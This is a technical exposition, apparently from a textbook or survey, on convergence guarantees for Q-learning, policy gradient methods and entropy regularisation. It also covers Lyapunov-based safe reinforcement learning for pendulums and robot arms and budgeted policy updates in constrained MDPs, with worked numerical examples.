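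The error in Q also limits the welfare gap. If every entry is within d of Q*, the action with the highest estimated value has a true value at most 2d below that of the best action. An agent can lose up to that much at every step, so its welfare gap is at most 2d/(1 − γ), or 20d when γ = 0.9.

The gap can still grow while the error falls. Suppose two actions have true values 1 and 0.9. Estimates of 0.5 and 0.3 have a largest error of 0.6 but rank the actions correctly. Estimates of 0.6 and 0.7 have a largest error of 0.4, but an agent that chooses the action with the higher estimate picks the worse one.

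### Q-learning and the largest error

Value iteration requires the transition probabilities, whereas Q-learning uses sampled transitions. In its synchronous form, the trainer draws one next state s′ for every pair (s, a) and makes the update

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η[r(s, a) + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

Here the table Q takes the place of θ, and the trainer controls the step size η. The mean of the new table is (1 − η)Q + ηH(Q), and its distance from Q* is at most 1 − η + ηγ = 1 − η(1 − γ) times the old distance. With η = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, this factor is 0.99.

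That is the error of the mean table, but an expected-decrease condition uses the mean of the error, which can be larger. Suppose two entries each have an error of 1, and independent noise changes each error by +0.1 or −0.1 with equal probability. The largest error in the mean table is still 1, but the largest error in a noisy table is 1.1 with probability 3/4 and 0.9 with probability 1/4, so its mean is 1.05.

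One can bound the effect of noise by adding its largest entry to the error:

E‖new error‖∞ ≤ (1 − η(1 − γ))‖error‖∞ + η E‖noise‖∞.

This has the right form, with α = η(1 − γ) and c = η E‖noise‖∞. But η cancels in the floor c/α, as it did for a biased gradient. If the largest noise entry averages 1 and γ = 0.9, the floor is 10. When all values lie between 0 and 10, no error can exceed 10 anyway, so this argument guarantees nothing, however small the steps are.

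Noise with mean zero adds only a term of order η² to the squared Euclidean length on average, because the cross term between error and noise averages to zero. But the maximum norm has corners wherever two entries tie for largest, where noise has an effect of order η. The solution is to replace the maximum norm with a smooth function close enough to it to preserve the contraction.

### Smooth substitutes for the maximum norm

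Lee and Na, in *A Smooth Polynomial Lyapunov Certificate for Convergence of Q-Learning*, use a sum of high even powers. Let eᵢ be the errors in the n entries of Q, and let P = Σeᵢ²ᵖ/(2p). In the continuous-time version of synchronous Q-learning without noise, each eᵢ changes at the rate hᵢ − eᵢ, where hᵢ is the error in the same entry of H(Q). Therefore

dP/dt = Σeᵢ²ᵖ⁻¹(hᵢ − eᵢ) ≤ −(1 − γn^(1/2p)) Σeᵢ²ᵖ.

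The inequality holds because no hᵢ is larger than γ‖e‖∞, and the 2p-th root of Σeᵢ²ᵖ is at most n^(1/2p) times ‖e‖∞. P therefore falls if 2p is large enough compared with ln n/ln(1/γ). For 1,000 entries and γ = 0.9, the lowest degree that the theorem covers is 68, where the factor in brackets is about 0.004. At degree 200 it is 0.068, and it approaches 1 − γ = 0.1 as the degree grows.

If the trainer updates some entries more often than others, weighting each term by the inverse of its update frequency preserves the result. Lee and Na then prove that Q-learning itself converges with probability one if the samples are independent and the step sizes shrink on a suitable schedule. They stress that their result is asymptotic, so it gives no bound on training time.

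For a finite-time bound, Chen, Maguluri and colleagues (2020), in *Finite-Sample Analysis of Stochastic Approximation Using Smooth Convex Envelopes*, round off the corners of the squared maximum norm. Their Lyapunov function is

M(e) = min over u of [½‖u‖∞² + ‖e − u‖²/(2ν)],

where the second norm is a smooth one and ν > 0 sets the amount of rounding. M stays within constant factors of ½‖e‖∞², so it inherits the contraction. It is also smooth, so noise adds only a term of order η². Given the past, M meets the expected-decrease condition with α proportional to η and c proportional to η². The floor is now proportional to η, and the trainer can lower it by taking smaller steps.

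The constants depend on the number of entries only through its logarithm, but they are still large. For 1,000 entries and γ = 0.9, the general bounds on these constants guarantee the result only for step sizes η up to about 0.000004. At that step size, the first term of the squared-error bound takes over three million updates to halve. These are worst-case figures, and Q-learning with η = 0.1 may work well even though the guarantee does not cover it.

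In practice, an agent usually updates only the entry for the action it has just taken. Chen and Maguluri (2026), in *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms*, extend the method to this case. The mean update's factor becomes 1 − ηm(1 − γ), where m is the frequency of the least-sampled state-action pair. With 1,000 equally frequent pairs, the factor of 0.99 rises to 0.99999. If the agent never tries some pair, m is zero and the guarantee no longer holds. Chen and Maguluri acknowledge that the sample count from their general bound is higher than the best possible method needs.

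Q-learning thus meets the condition. The trainer can find α without knowing W* because α depends on γ and η, which the trainer chooses, and on sampling frequencies, which the trainer can measure.

### Softmax policy gradients

Policy gradient methods change the policy directly. In a small problem, the policy can be a softmax with one parameter θ(s, a) per state and action, so that π(a|s) is proportional to exp(θ(s, a)). The simplest case is a bandit, which has one state and γ = 0. In a bandit, W = Σπ(a)r(a), and V is the best action's reward minus W.

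The gradient of W with respect to θ(a) is π(a)(r(a) − W). For the best action a*, this equals π(a*)V, and a vector is at least as long as any of its coordinates. This proves a result of Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*:

‖∇W‖ ≥ π(a*)V.

Gradient domination would require ‖∇W‖² ≥ 2μV with a fixed μ. Here the bound on ‖∇W‖² is π(a*)²V², which shrinks faster than V. Mei and colleagues show that the curvature is at most 5/2, so an exact gradient step with η = 2/5 gives

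V′ ≤ V − π(a*)²V²/5.

The guaranteed share of the gap that an update removes is therefore π(a*)²V/5, which depends on both the policy and the gap.

| π(a*) | V | Guaranteed fall | Share of V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0125 | 2.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.000125 | 0.25% |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.000005 | 0.001% |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.00000005 | 0.0001% |

Let c be the lowest value of π(a*) during a run. Dividing the inequality by VV′ shows that 1/V grows by at least c²/5 per update, so V is at most 5/(c²t) at the t-th policy of the run. With c = 0.01, this bound is 50,000/t, which takes a million updates to fall to 0.05. If the run starts from a uniform policy over K actions, c is 1/K and the bound is 5K²/t.

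No proof could improve this to a geometric rate. Mei and colleagues prove that for learning rates up to 1, the gap is eventually at least δ²/(6t), where δ is the difference in reward between the best and second-best actions. If some fixed positive α satisfied V′ ≤ (1 − α)V at every update, the gap would eventually fall below this bound, so no such α exists.

The starting policy also affects how quickly training approaches the best policy. Mei and colleagues ran exact gradient steps on a bandit with rewards 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. Starting from probabilities (0.05, 0.01, 0.94), training came close to the best policy within 100 updates. Starting from (0.01, 0.05, 0.94), it needed more than 7,000 updates just to leave the neighbourhood of the second-best action. V fell in both runs, but in the slow one the probability of the best action also fell at first, because the second-best action started out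 five times as likely and gained probability faster.

With several states, the bound is still of order 1/t, but it requires training to start from every state with positive probability. It also contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)⁶, which is a million when γ = 0.9. Cen, Cheng and colleagues (2020) later reported in *Fast Global Convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Methods with Entropy Regularization* that softmax policy gradients take time exponential in the number of states and 1/(1 − γ) on some problems.

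### Natural gradients

A softmax policy assigns an action probability 1 only in the limit as θ goes to infinity, so the gradient and plain gradient steps become tiny near the best policy. Longer updates could do better. The shortest update that meets ⟨∇V, Δ⟩ ≤ −αV has length αV/‖∇V‖. In a bandit, this length is at most α/π(a*), which doesn't grow as V goes to zero.

Natural policy gradient takes such longer steps by measuring an update by its effect on the policy's probabilities. In the terms of the correction formula, the matrix M is the Fisher information matrix, which weights each change in θ by that effect. With softmax parameters, the update is

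π′(a|s) ∝ π(a|s) exp(ηQ(s, a)),

where Q is the current policy's table of action values. In θ, the trainer just adds ηQ(s, a), so a small π(a|s) no longer slows the update.

Suppose two actions have rewards 1 and 0.5, and the policy initially chooses the better one with probability 0.01. With η = 0.4, each natural gradient step multiplies the odds of the better action by e^0.2, or about 1.22, and its probability passes one half after 23 updates. Plain gradient steps with the same η need about 270. The share of the gap that a natural gradient step removes starts at 0.2% and rises towards 18%. A fixed α therefore exists for this run, but it depends on the starting policy.

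*On the Linear convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Algorithm* (Khodadadian, Jhunjhunwala and colleagues, 2021) proves a geometric rate for problems with several states, but only after a threshold number of updates that depends on δ, the smallest amount by which any non-optimal action falls short of the best action in Q*. With γ = 0.9, δ = 0.1, η = 1 and four actions, one version of the bound has a threshold of about 2,030 updates and then shrinks by about 5% per update. The paper also proves that in one-state problems the gap can't shrink faster than the rate e^(−ηδ) per update in the long run. The trainer usually doesn't know δ, so can't use the theorem to work out when the geometric phase begins.

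Longer steps remove the dependence on δ. As η grows without limit, the update becomes policy iteration, which switches to the action with the highest Q in every state. Because H is a contraction and the new policy's values are at least as high as H(Q), the largest shortfall from Q* falls to at most γ times its previous size. Q here holds the policy's true action values, so this shortfall measures welfare directly, unlike the error of an estimated table.

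Finite steps can also give a geometric rate from the start if they keep growing. Xiao (2022), in *On the Convergence Rates of Policy Gradient Methods*, proves this for geometrically increasing step sizes in a class of methods that includes natural policy gradient. *Optimal Convergence Rate for Exact Policy Mirror Descent* (2023) gives a limit on how fast such methods can converge with any step size. All these results assume exact action values. Khodadadian and colleagues point out that policy iteration's abrupt switches make it unstable when the trainer estimates these values from samples. This instability is one reason for trust regions, which limit how far an update may move the policy.

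If γ = 1, the Bellman operator may no longer be a contraction, but some convergence guarantees still hold. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs*, a 2025 paper, proves a geometric rate for natural policy gradient with increasing step sizes. The required increase depends on a constant that compares the states where training starts with those that a policy visits. If the constant is 10, the step size must grow by at least 11% per update. The trainer has to know this constant. With a fixed step size, the guaranteed rate is slower than geometric.

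### What entropy regularisation costs

Entropy regularisation adds τ times the policy's entropy, a measure of its randomness, to the objective. In a bandit, the best policy is then the softmax of r/τ, which gives every action a positive probability. Mei and colleagues show that the gradient's norm is at least the square root of the gap between the regularised objective and its maximum, times a factor that depends on the lowest action probability. Squaring this bound gives gradient domination. They also prove that the lowest action probability stays above a positive level during training, so plain gradient steps converge at a geometric rate.

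Combining regularisation with natural gradients removes the dependence on action probabilities. In a bandit, Cen and colleagues' update is equivalent to

θ′ = (1 − ητ)θ + ηr.

The distance between θ and r/τ shrinks by exactly the factor 1 − ητ with each update, wherever training starts. With several states, the regularised gap provably shrinks at a geometric rate, reaching ε after about ln(1/ε)/(ητ) updates, up to logarithmic factors. If the action values contain errors, the gap shrinks at the same rate until it reaches a level proportional to the largest error.

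But the regularised optimum does not maximise welfare. It scores at least as high on the regularised objective as the welfare-maximising policy, so its welfare gap is at most τ times its entropy, which is at most τ ln K for K actions. With several states, the bound is τ ln K/(1 − γ). For the bandit with rewards 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, with η = 0.1, the exact welfare gaps are as follows.

| τ | Fall in distance to r/τ per update | Welfare gap at the regularised optimum |
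|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.197 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.027 |
| 0.01 | 0.1% | 0.000005 |

A trainer who starts with a nearly perfect policy and uses τ = 1 ends with a welfare gap of 0.197, even though the regularised gap falls at every update. As in the retraining example, the certificate is valid but its target is wrong. Here, however, the trainer can limit the welfare gap by choosing τ.

With exact rewards, a step size of η = 1/τ reaches the regularised optimum in one update for any τ, so learning need not be slow when τ is small. But that update sets θ to r/τ, so a small τ magnifies errors in the estimated rewards. With τ = 0.01, an error of 0.1 changes θ by 10, which is enough to cancel the best action's lead over the second-best.

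Mei and colleagues suggest either turning regularisation off after a first phase or gradually reducing τ. The length of the first phase depends on δ, which is unknown, but they propose ending it when the policy hardly changes. They leave the general rate for a gradually decreasing τ as an open problem.

### Learning from sampled rewards

In a real bandit, the trainer sees only the reward Y of the action a that the agent took. The standard update raises θ for that action by η(1 − π(a))Y and lowers θ for every other action b by ηπ(b)Y. The expected update is a plain gradient step. As the policy puts nearly all its probability on one action, the updates and their noise usually become tiny. A constant step size therefore doesn't create the error floor that it does in Q-learning.

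*Small steps no more* (2025) proves that the method also converges to the best policy with any constant learning rate, however large. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) extends this to policies whose θ is a linear function of the actions' features, under conditions on those features. After T rounds, the average gap is of order ln T/T, but this rate too is asymptotic, so a run may first spend a very long time on a poor action.

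Lyapunov functions show how progress slows near the best policy. In *Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026), the Lyapunov function's expected fall per update is at least ηδ times the sum of the squared probabilities of the non-optimal actions. Near the best policy, this bound is on the order of the squared gap, as with exact gradients. The expected falls can't add up to more than the function's starting value, so the probabilities of the non-optimal actions go to zero.

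Lattimore (2026), in *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, obtains a bound for a finite run of n rounds. His function rises on average by at least η/2 times the current gap and has a known ceiling, which limits the total of all the gaps. With k actions, the total is at most of order k ln k ln n/η. The argument works only while no optimal action's θ falls more than 1 below that of a worse action. To keep the chance of this small, his theorem requires

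η ≤ δ²/(120 D ln(nk)),

where D is the largest difference in mean reward between the best action and any other.

Lattimore calls this requirement disappointing. A lower bound in his earlier continuous-time paper, *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (2026), suggests that it can't be relaxed much. If η is a large enough multiple of δ², the total gap grows in proportion to n in some problems. With ten actions, δ = 0.1 and D = 1, the theorem allows a step of only about 0.000005 for a million rounds. Even if the constant hidden in "of order" is 1, the bound improves on the worst possible total only after about a hundred million rounds. The trainer also has to know δ to choose the step, before training has identified the best action.

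## Learning to control a pendulum without leaving a certified region

A bad policy during training can wreck a robot or injure someone nearby, whereas in a bandit problem it only loses some reward. Engineers therefore want a guarantee about the agent's behavior while it is learning, in the form of a certificate over states. Much of the work on such guarantees uses a pendulum because its motion is simple to describe and it easily loses its balance.

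### Actions that all lower the Lyapunov function

In *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Perkins and Barto (2002) restrict the agent to actions that either bring the system into the goal set or lower a Lyapunov function V by at least a fixed amount d. The agent then reaches the goal within V/d steps (rounded up), whichever of these actions it picks. The proof doesn't depend on the learning algorithm, so it also holds for random exploration and badly trained policies.

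Perkins and Barto's pendulum must swing from hanging down to standing upright. Gravity exerts a torque of up to 1 and the motor at most 0.225, so the motor must build up energy by swinging the pendulum back and forth. With φ the angle from upright and ω the angular velocity, the energy is E = 1 + cos φ + ω²/2, which is 0 when the pendulum hangs at rest and 2 when it stands upright. Once E is exactly 2, the motor can switch off and the pendulum coasts to the top. They therefore use V = 2 − E.

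A torque u changes E at the rate ωu, so pushing in the direction of motion always adds energy. At full torque, the gain is 0.225 times the angle the pendulum sweeps through, so reaching E = 2 takes about 8.9 radians of swinging in total. Each second, the agent chooses between two controllers that push in the direction of motion, one with full torque and the other with half. Both reduce their push near angles where it would balance gravity, so the pendulum can't stall. Perkins and Barto prove that either choice adds at least a fixed amount of energy per second.

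They compared this agent with three others that had less knowledge built in, running each design 25 times for 20,000 trials. The table gives results from test trials, in which the agents did not explore. A trial that failed to reach the goal ended after 900 steps.

| Available controllers | Reached goal, first 10 trials | Mean time, first 10 trials | Mean time, last 1,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
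| Full or half torque along the motion | 100% | 25.4 s | 21.0 s |
| The same, plus constant torque either way | 96.0% | 70.7 s | 19.8 s |
| Constant torque either way | 82.4% | 222 s | 19.5 s |
| Constant torque either way, plus a balancing controller for use near the top | 50.4% | 584 s | 18.7 s |

The second agent had both of the safe controllers but was free not to use them, and some of its test trials never reached the goal. So the guarantee depends on excluding the other actions. The exclusion also made the first agent the slowest. A faster policy sometimes pushes against the pendulum's motion to turn it round quickly, because energy builds up faster when the pendulum moves fast. V doesn't fall during that push, so the first agent can't use it.

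The same trade-off appeared with a simulated three-joint robot arm. The constrained agent's final average cost was 320, compared with 284 for the unconstrained agent, but its highest cost in a single test trial was 2,412, compared with 244,510.

The certificate restricts the agent's actions but not the updates to θ, so it can't show that training improves the policy. An agent that chooses at random between the two safe controllers has the same certificate as one trained for 20,000 trials.

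The designer must already know the system's equation of motion, a suitable V, and several controllers that provably lower V. Perkins and Barto acknowledge that someone who knows the dynamics can train the agent in simulation, where safety during learning isn't an issue. The guarantee would be more useful for a system whose dynamics the designer knows only roughly.

### One cycle of safe learning

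*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) treats that case. The next state is f(x, u), where x is the current state and u is the action. The designer starts with an approximate model of f, a Lyapunov function V, and an initial policy that works near the target, then learns the model's errors from measurements.

The method certifies a region of attraction, a set of states from which the policy brings the system to the target without leaving the set. The states with V ≤ ℓ form such a region if V falls at every one of them except the target. The aim of each cycle is to raise the level ℓ.

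The cycle starts with a prediction. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that attaches an uncertainty to each of its predictions, gives an estimate μ of the next state and a standard deviation σ, which is small near past measurements. Suppose that the true next state is within βσ of μ, and that V changes by at most K_V per unit of distance. The next value of V is then at most

V(μ) + K_V βσ.

The computer must now check that this upper bound is below V(x) throughout the region. It can't test infinitely many states, so it tests a grid on which every state is within τ of some grid point. Moving from a grid point to a state at distance τ changes V(x) by at most K_V τ. It also changes the policy's action by at most K_π τ, and the next state by at most K_f(1 + K_π)τ, where K_π and K_f limit how sharply the policy and the dynamics respond. Each grid point therefore has to pass with a margin:

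V(μ) + K_V βσ < V(x) − [K_V K_f(1 + K_π) + K_V]τ.

For example, let K_V = 2, K_f = 1.1, K_π = 3 and τ = 0.01, which makes the margin 0.108. At a grid point with V(x) = 1, V(μ) = 0.8, β = 2 and σ = 0.02, the upper bound is 0.88. The point passes because this is below V(x) minus the margin, which is 0.892. With σ = 0.03 the bound is 0.92 and the point fails, but more measurements nearby could fix that. With τ = 0.02 the bound would have to be below 0.784, which no amount of data can achieve. Very close to the target, V is smaller than the margin and the test can never succeed, so Berkenkamp and colleagues count the initial policy's safe states and actions as certified from the start.

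Finding the policy with the largest certifiable ℓ is intractable, so the trainer updates the policy by stochastic gradient descent on its expected cost plus a penalty for states that fail the test or come close to failing it. The trainer then computes the largest ℓ for which every grid point with V ≤ ℓ passes under the new policy. If the region has shrunk, the trainer can return to the previous policy. The certificate determines in which states the agent may use the new policy, but it doesn't limit the length of the update Δ. A policy that reacts sharply to small changes in the state has a large K_π and needs a larger margin, so smooth policies pass the test more easily.

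The agent then gathers data inside the region by looking for the state and action with the most uncertain outcome, among those for which the upper bound on the next V is at most ℓ. Such an action may raise V, but the next state is still in the region, and from there the certified policy can bring the system back. The new measurement reduces σ, so more grid points pass and the next cycle can certify a larger region.

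Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that, for an idealised version of this process, with high probability every certified region lies inside the true region of attraction and no measurement takes the system out of that region of attraction. After finitely many measurements, the agent has also explored at least as much as a comparison algorithm that is given the next value of V, to within a chosen accuracy, everywhere it can safely reach. The practical algorithm keeps the safety guarantee but not the exploration guarantee.

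### The pendulum experiment

The test was a simulated pendulum that started near upright, with a motor too weak to recover it beyond a certain angle. The approximate model was linear, with too small a mass and no friction. The best policy for this model pushed too weakly and was stable only in a small region. The learned policy was a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units each, and V was an estimate of the total future cost.

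After 50 measurements, the certified region was much larger and still lay inside the true one. The learned policy controlled the pendulum far better than the initial one, and the pendulum never fell during learning. Berkenkamp and colleagues show these gains in plots. They compare the learned policy only with the initial one, so the experiment doesn't show how much the safety condition reduced performance.

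The guarantee in the experiment was weaker than the one in the theorem. The theorem requires the model's error bounds to hold at all states and actions at once, and the β that ensures this is very conservative. To learn from less data, Berkenkamp and colleagues set β = 2, which gives high confidence only at each state separately. If each upper bound had a 2% chance of being too low, the bound would be too low at an average of 200 out of 10,000 grid points.

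### Assumptions and the size of the grid

The theorem also assumes that the system has no random disturbances, that the agent observes the full state, and that the designer knows the constants K. The result also depends on the choice of V, because the method can certify only regions of the form V ≤ ℓ. If the true region of attraction has a different shape, the method cannot certify all of it.

Future cost is a natural choice for V because, without discounting, it falls at each step by that step's cost. With discounting, V(x) = r + γV(next state), where r is the present cost, so V falls only if r > (1 − γ)V(x). For example, if γ = 0.9 and V(x) = 10, V falls only if r is above 1. A value function is therefore only a candidate Lyapunov function until it passes the grid test.

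The grid is the main obstacle to using the method on larger systems. Berkenkamp and colleagues measure distance by adding the differences in all coordinates, so on a grid with spacing s in n dimensions, a state can be up to ns/2 from the nearest point. Keeping τ fixed requires a spacing of 2τ/n. With coordinates scaled to run from 0 to 1 and τ = 0.01, the grid grows with n as follows.

| System | Dimensions | Points per dimension | Grid points | Time at a million checks per second |
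|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 100 | 10,000 | 0.01 seconds |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | 200 | 1.6 billion | 27 minutes |
| Arm with three joints | 6 | 300 | 7 × 10¹⁴ | 23 years |
| Drone | 12 | 600 | 2 × 10³³ | 7 × 10¹⁹ years |

The check needn't run in real time, because the agent can keep using its last certified policy. Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest an adaptive grid for larger systems, but even a much coarser grid would be infeasible for the drone.

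A grid over parameters is even less feasible. The pendulum's small network has about 1,200 parameters, and a grid with just two values for each would have more than 10³⁵⁰ points. A growing region of attraction also doesn't mean that θ is approaching the best policy. In the earlier example sₜ₊₁ = (1.2 − θ)sₜ, the policy θ = 0.3 already brings the agent to its target from any start. The region can't grow any further, so trying to enlarge it gives no reason to change θ to the best value, 1.2. In Berkenkamp and colleagues' method, any such improvement has to come from gradient descent on the cost, which they do not prove converges.

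### From certified regions to shields

Later work replaced several parts of the method. *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2019) computes confidence bounds for whole predicted trajectories and requires each plan to end in a known safe set, which ensures that a safe action exists at every later step. The paper tests this approach on a pendulum and on a pole balanced on a cart.

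Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, call the need for a safe initial policy a drawback of the 2017 approach. They report that the field has since shifted decisively towards methods that learn without a model of the dynamics. Some of these methods train a neural network to serve as V, and others limit the expected total of safety violations, which doesn't guarantee that every run is safe. The certificate is less certain without the model and the grid. Kushwaha and Biron list its validity under approximation and changing data as an open problem, and they consider high-dimensional and partly observed systems the main barrier to wider use.

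A shield checks each action just before the agent takes it, and changes the action if necessary. Perkins and Barto's robot arm had a simple version, which switched to a safe controller whenever another controller would not lower V fast enough. Cirrincione and Fagiolini (2026), in *Learned Lyapunov Certificates for Safe Residual Reinforcement Learning on Euler–Lagrange Systems*, make the smallest possible change instead. Let a be the rate at which V changes without any torque, and let the vector b give the effect of each motor's torque on that rate. If the policy proposes the torques u₀, the shield applies

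u = u₀ − [max(0, a + ⟨b, u₀⟩ + αV)/‖b‖²] b.

This is the correction formula for a gradient step, with torques in place of parameter changes and an extra term a for the arm's own motion. It takes one line of arithmetic per action and needs no grid. If the shield's model is exact, V decreases at a rate of at least αV.

Where b = 0, the motors don't affect V, and the shield works only if the arm's own motion lowers V fast enough. Cirrincione and Fagiolini prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient for a solution to exist everywhere. Many states besides the target have b = 0, because motors act directly only on velocities. Since b is small near these states and the theorem places no limit on u, the formula can give torques beyond what any real motor supplies.

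The arm's dynamics again come from a learned model, in this case a neural network. The shield therefore needs a margin equal to the largest model error times the steepest slope of V, which Cirrincione and Fagiolini cautiously estimate at 600. At V = 10 and α = 0.2, V must fall at a rate of at least 2, and a model error of 0.01 adds 6 to that requirement. The theorem requires the model's largest error, but training measures its average error.

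They check V itself with random samples instead of a grid. With N samples in n dimensions, the error bound shrinks like N^(−1/(n+2)), so halving it takes 2^(n+2) times as many samples. For an arm with two joints, n is 10 in their simplest setting, and the factor is 4,096. By the same count, an arm with seven joints has n = 35, and the factor is about 137 billion.

In tests on a two-joint arm, tracking error fell by 41% under ordinary friction and by 24% under more aggressive friction. Cirrincione and Fagiolini attribute most of the gain to the learned V. The method still needs a safe starting point, because the network only adds limited corrections to a conventional controller that already works. They separately prove that the policy, V and the penalty for violations converge together during training, but only to a stationary point, which may be far from the best policy. They also list five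 ways their actual algorithm departs from the proof's assumptions.

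## Policy updates under a safety budget

Many agents have no single safe state to reach, and their safety depends on how much harm they do over a whole run. For example, a delivery robot may sometimes have to cross a crowded hall, but its operator wants to limit how often it does.

A constrained Markov decision process adds such a limit to the usual model. Each state s has a safety cost d(s) ≥ 0, separate from the reward, and the operator sets a budget d₀. Let D(s) be the expected total safety cost of a run that starts in s and follows the policy. The trainer looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those with D(s₀) ≤ d₀, where s₀ is the starting state. Every run ends within a fixed number of steps, so the totals are finite without discounting.

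The budget limits only the mean, so some runs can still far exceed it. *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2018) also covers the case where a single visit to a hazardous state is already serious. The designer then counts the first visit as 1 and later visits as 0, so D(s₀) is the probability that a run ever enters such a state, and d₀ = 0.01 keeps that probability to at most 1%.

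### Splitting the budget among the states

Changing the policy in one state can change the cost of everything that follows, so it is hard to tell from that state alone whether the policy still stays within the budget. Chow and colleagues replace the limit on total cost with a condition on each state.

The method starts from a baseline policy that keeps within the budget, such as one that minimises the safety cost. Let D_B(s) be the baseline's expected total safety cost from state s, so that d₀ − D_B(s₀) of the budget is unspent. Let ε(s) ≥ 0 be an auxiliary cost added in each state, and let L(s) be the expected total of d + ε when a run starts in s and follows the baseline. (L is now a function of the state, no longer a bound on curvature.) L is zero once the run has ended. L(s₀) equals D_B(s₀) plus the expected total of ε, so L(s₀) ≤ d₀ if the expected total of ε is at most the unspent budget.

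Take any policy that meets the following condition in every state, where s′ is the next state:

d(s) + E[L(s′)] ≤ L(s).

L then falls on average by at least the safety cost of each step. Applying the condition to the first state, then to the second, and so on gives

L(s₀) ≥ d(s₀) + E[L(s₁)] ≥ d(s₀) + E[d(s₁)] + E[L(s₂)] ≥ … ≥ D(s₀).

The last inequality holds because L is zero at the end of the run. So D(s₀) ≤ L(s₀) ≤ d₀, and the policy stays within the budget.

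The baseline meets the condition with ε(s) to spare, since under the baseline L(s) = d(s) + ε(s) + E[L(s′)]. In state s, a new policy can therefore raise the expected next value of L by up to ε(s) above its value under the baseline. Like the stability certificates for the pendulum, L is a certificate over states. It proves that a policy keeps the budget, regardless of how much reward the policy earns.

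### Safe policy iteration

Chow and colleagues build an algorithm on this condition. Each cycle has three steps:

1. Compute the current policy's expected reward and safety cost from every state. Then choose ε by linear programming, making the sum of ε(s) over all states as large as possible while its expected total stays within the unspent budget. This gives L.
2. In each state, choose the action probabilities that maximise the expected reward of the next step plus the current policy's expected reward from then on, subject to the condition on L. Both are linear in the probabilities, so this is a small linear program for each state.
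3. Make the new policy the baseline and repeat.

If the first policy is safe, the proof above shows that every later one is too. The expected reward from each state also never falls, because the current policy always meets the condition and the second step can do no worse than keep that policy. So if reward measures welfare, the welfare gap never rises. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that each cycle removes some minimum share α of the gap. Chow and colleagues prove that the policies converge if extra terms make the solution of each program unique, though the limit may not be the best policy.

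For optimality they need the baseline to be close to the best policy already. Suppose runs last at most T steps and each step costs at most 1. One part of their assumption is that in every state, the total variation distance between the two policies' action probabilities (half the sum of the absolute differences) is at most

(d₀ − D_B(s₀))/(2T²).

With a suitable ε, the best policy then satisfies the condition on L, and dynamic programming finds it. For T = 200 and d₀ = 5, the allowed distance between the starting policy and the best one is at most about 0.00006. Two policies that close would take identical actions throughout nearly 99% of runs, so the theorem is little help in getting from a poor policy to a good one. The trainer also can't easily check that the policies are this close, since the best policy is unknown. Chow and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that their iteration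 has no optimality guarantee.

### A robot with three states

Suppose a delivery robot starts at A. It can carry one parcel straight to a crowded hall C, which earns 1, or go to a storeroom B. At B it can load more parcels and take them to C, which earns 3, or stop and earn nothing. A run ends after C. Each visit to C has a safety cost of 1, and the budget is 0.5, so the robot may enter the hall in at most half of its runs.

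The baseline always goes to B and stops. It takes two steps and leaves the whole budget unspent. The simplest choice of ε is the same value everywhere, here 0.5/2 = 0.25. Then L(B) = 0.25, L(A) = 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 and L(C) = 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. If the robot goes from A to C with probability p, the condition at A is

1.25p + 0.25(1 − p) ≤ 0.5, so p ≤ 0.25.

At B the condition is 1.25q ≤ 0.25, so the robot can go on to C with probability q of at most 0.2. Both moves earn reward, so the new policy makes each with the highest probability allowed. Its safety cost is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.4, within the budget, and its reward is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.2 × 3 = 0.7. Further cycles give the following policies.

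| Policy | A to C | B to C | Safety cost | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After 1 cycle | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| After 2 cycles | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.82 |
| After 3 cycles | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.84 |
| Limit | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| Best safe policy | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.50 |

The welfare gap falls from 1.5 to about 0.65 and stays there. To reach the best policy, the robot would have to stop going straight to C from A and go there more often from B. Once the budget is used up, ε is zero, and the condition at B rules out more visits to C. At A, going to C earns 1, while going to B earns only 0.77 on average under the current policy, so the improvement step does not switch to B. Each change would work only if the other were made too, but the algorithm handles each state separately. The closeness assumption fails here because it allows a distance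 of 0.028, and at B the baseline is 0.5 away from the best policy.

The linear program for ε does even worse in this example. Under the policy after one cycle, the robot visits C 0.4 times per run on average, less than any other state. The program therefore assigns the whole unspent budget of 0.1 to C, which gives ε(C) = 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. But the robot has no choice to make at C, so the budget has no effect there. None is left for A or B, and the iteration stops at a reward of 0.7. Chow and colleagues use a constant ε instead in their learning algorithms.

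### Penalties for overspending

The more common Lagrangian method turns the budget into a penalty. The trainer maximises

expected reward − λ(D(s₀) − d₀)

and adjusts the multiplier λ ≥ 0 along the way, raising it when the policy overspends and lowering it when the policy underspends. If some policy costs strictly less than the budget, there is a value of λ for which the best safe policy also maximises the penalised objective. The weakness is in how the trainer finds that value. If λ starts too low, only overspending can raise it.

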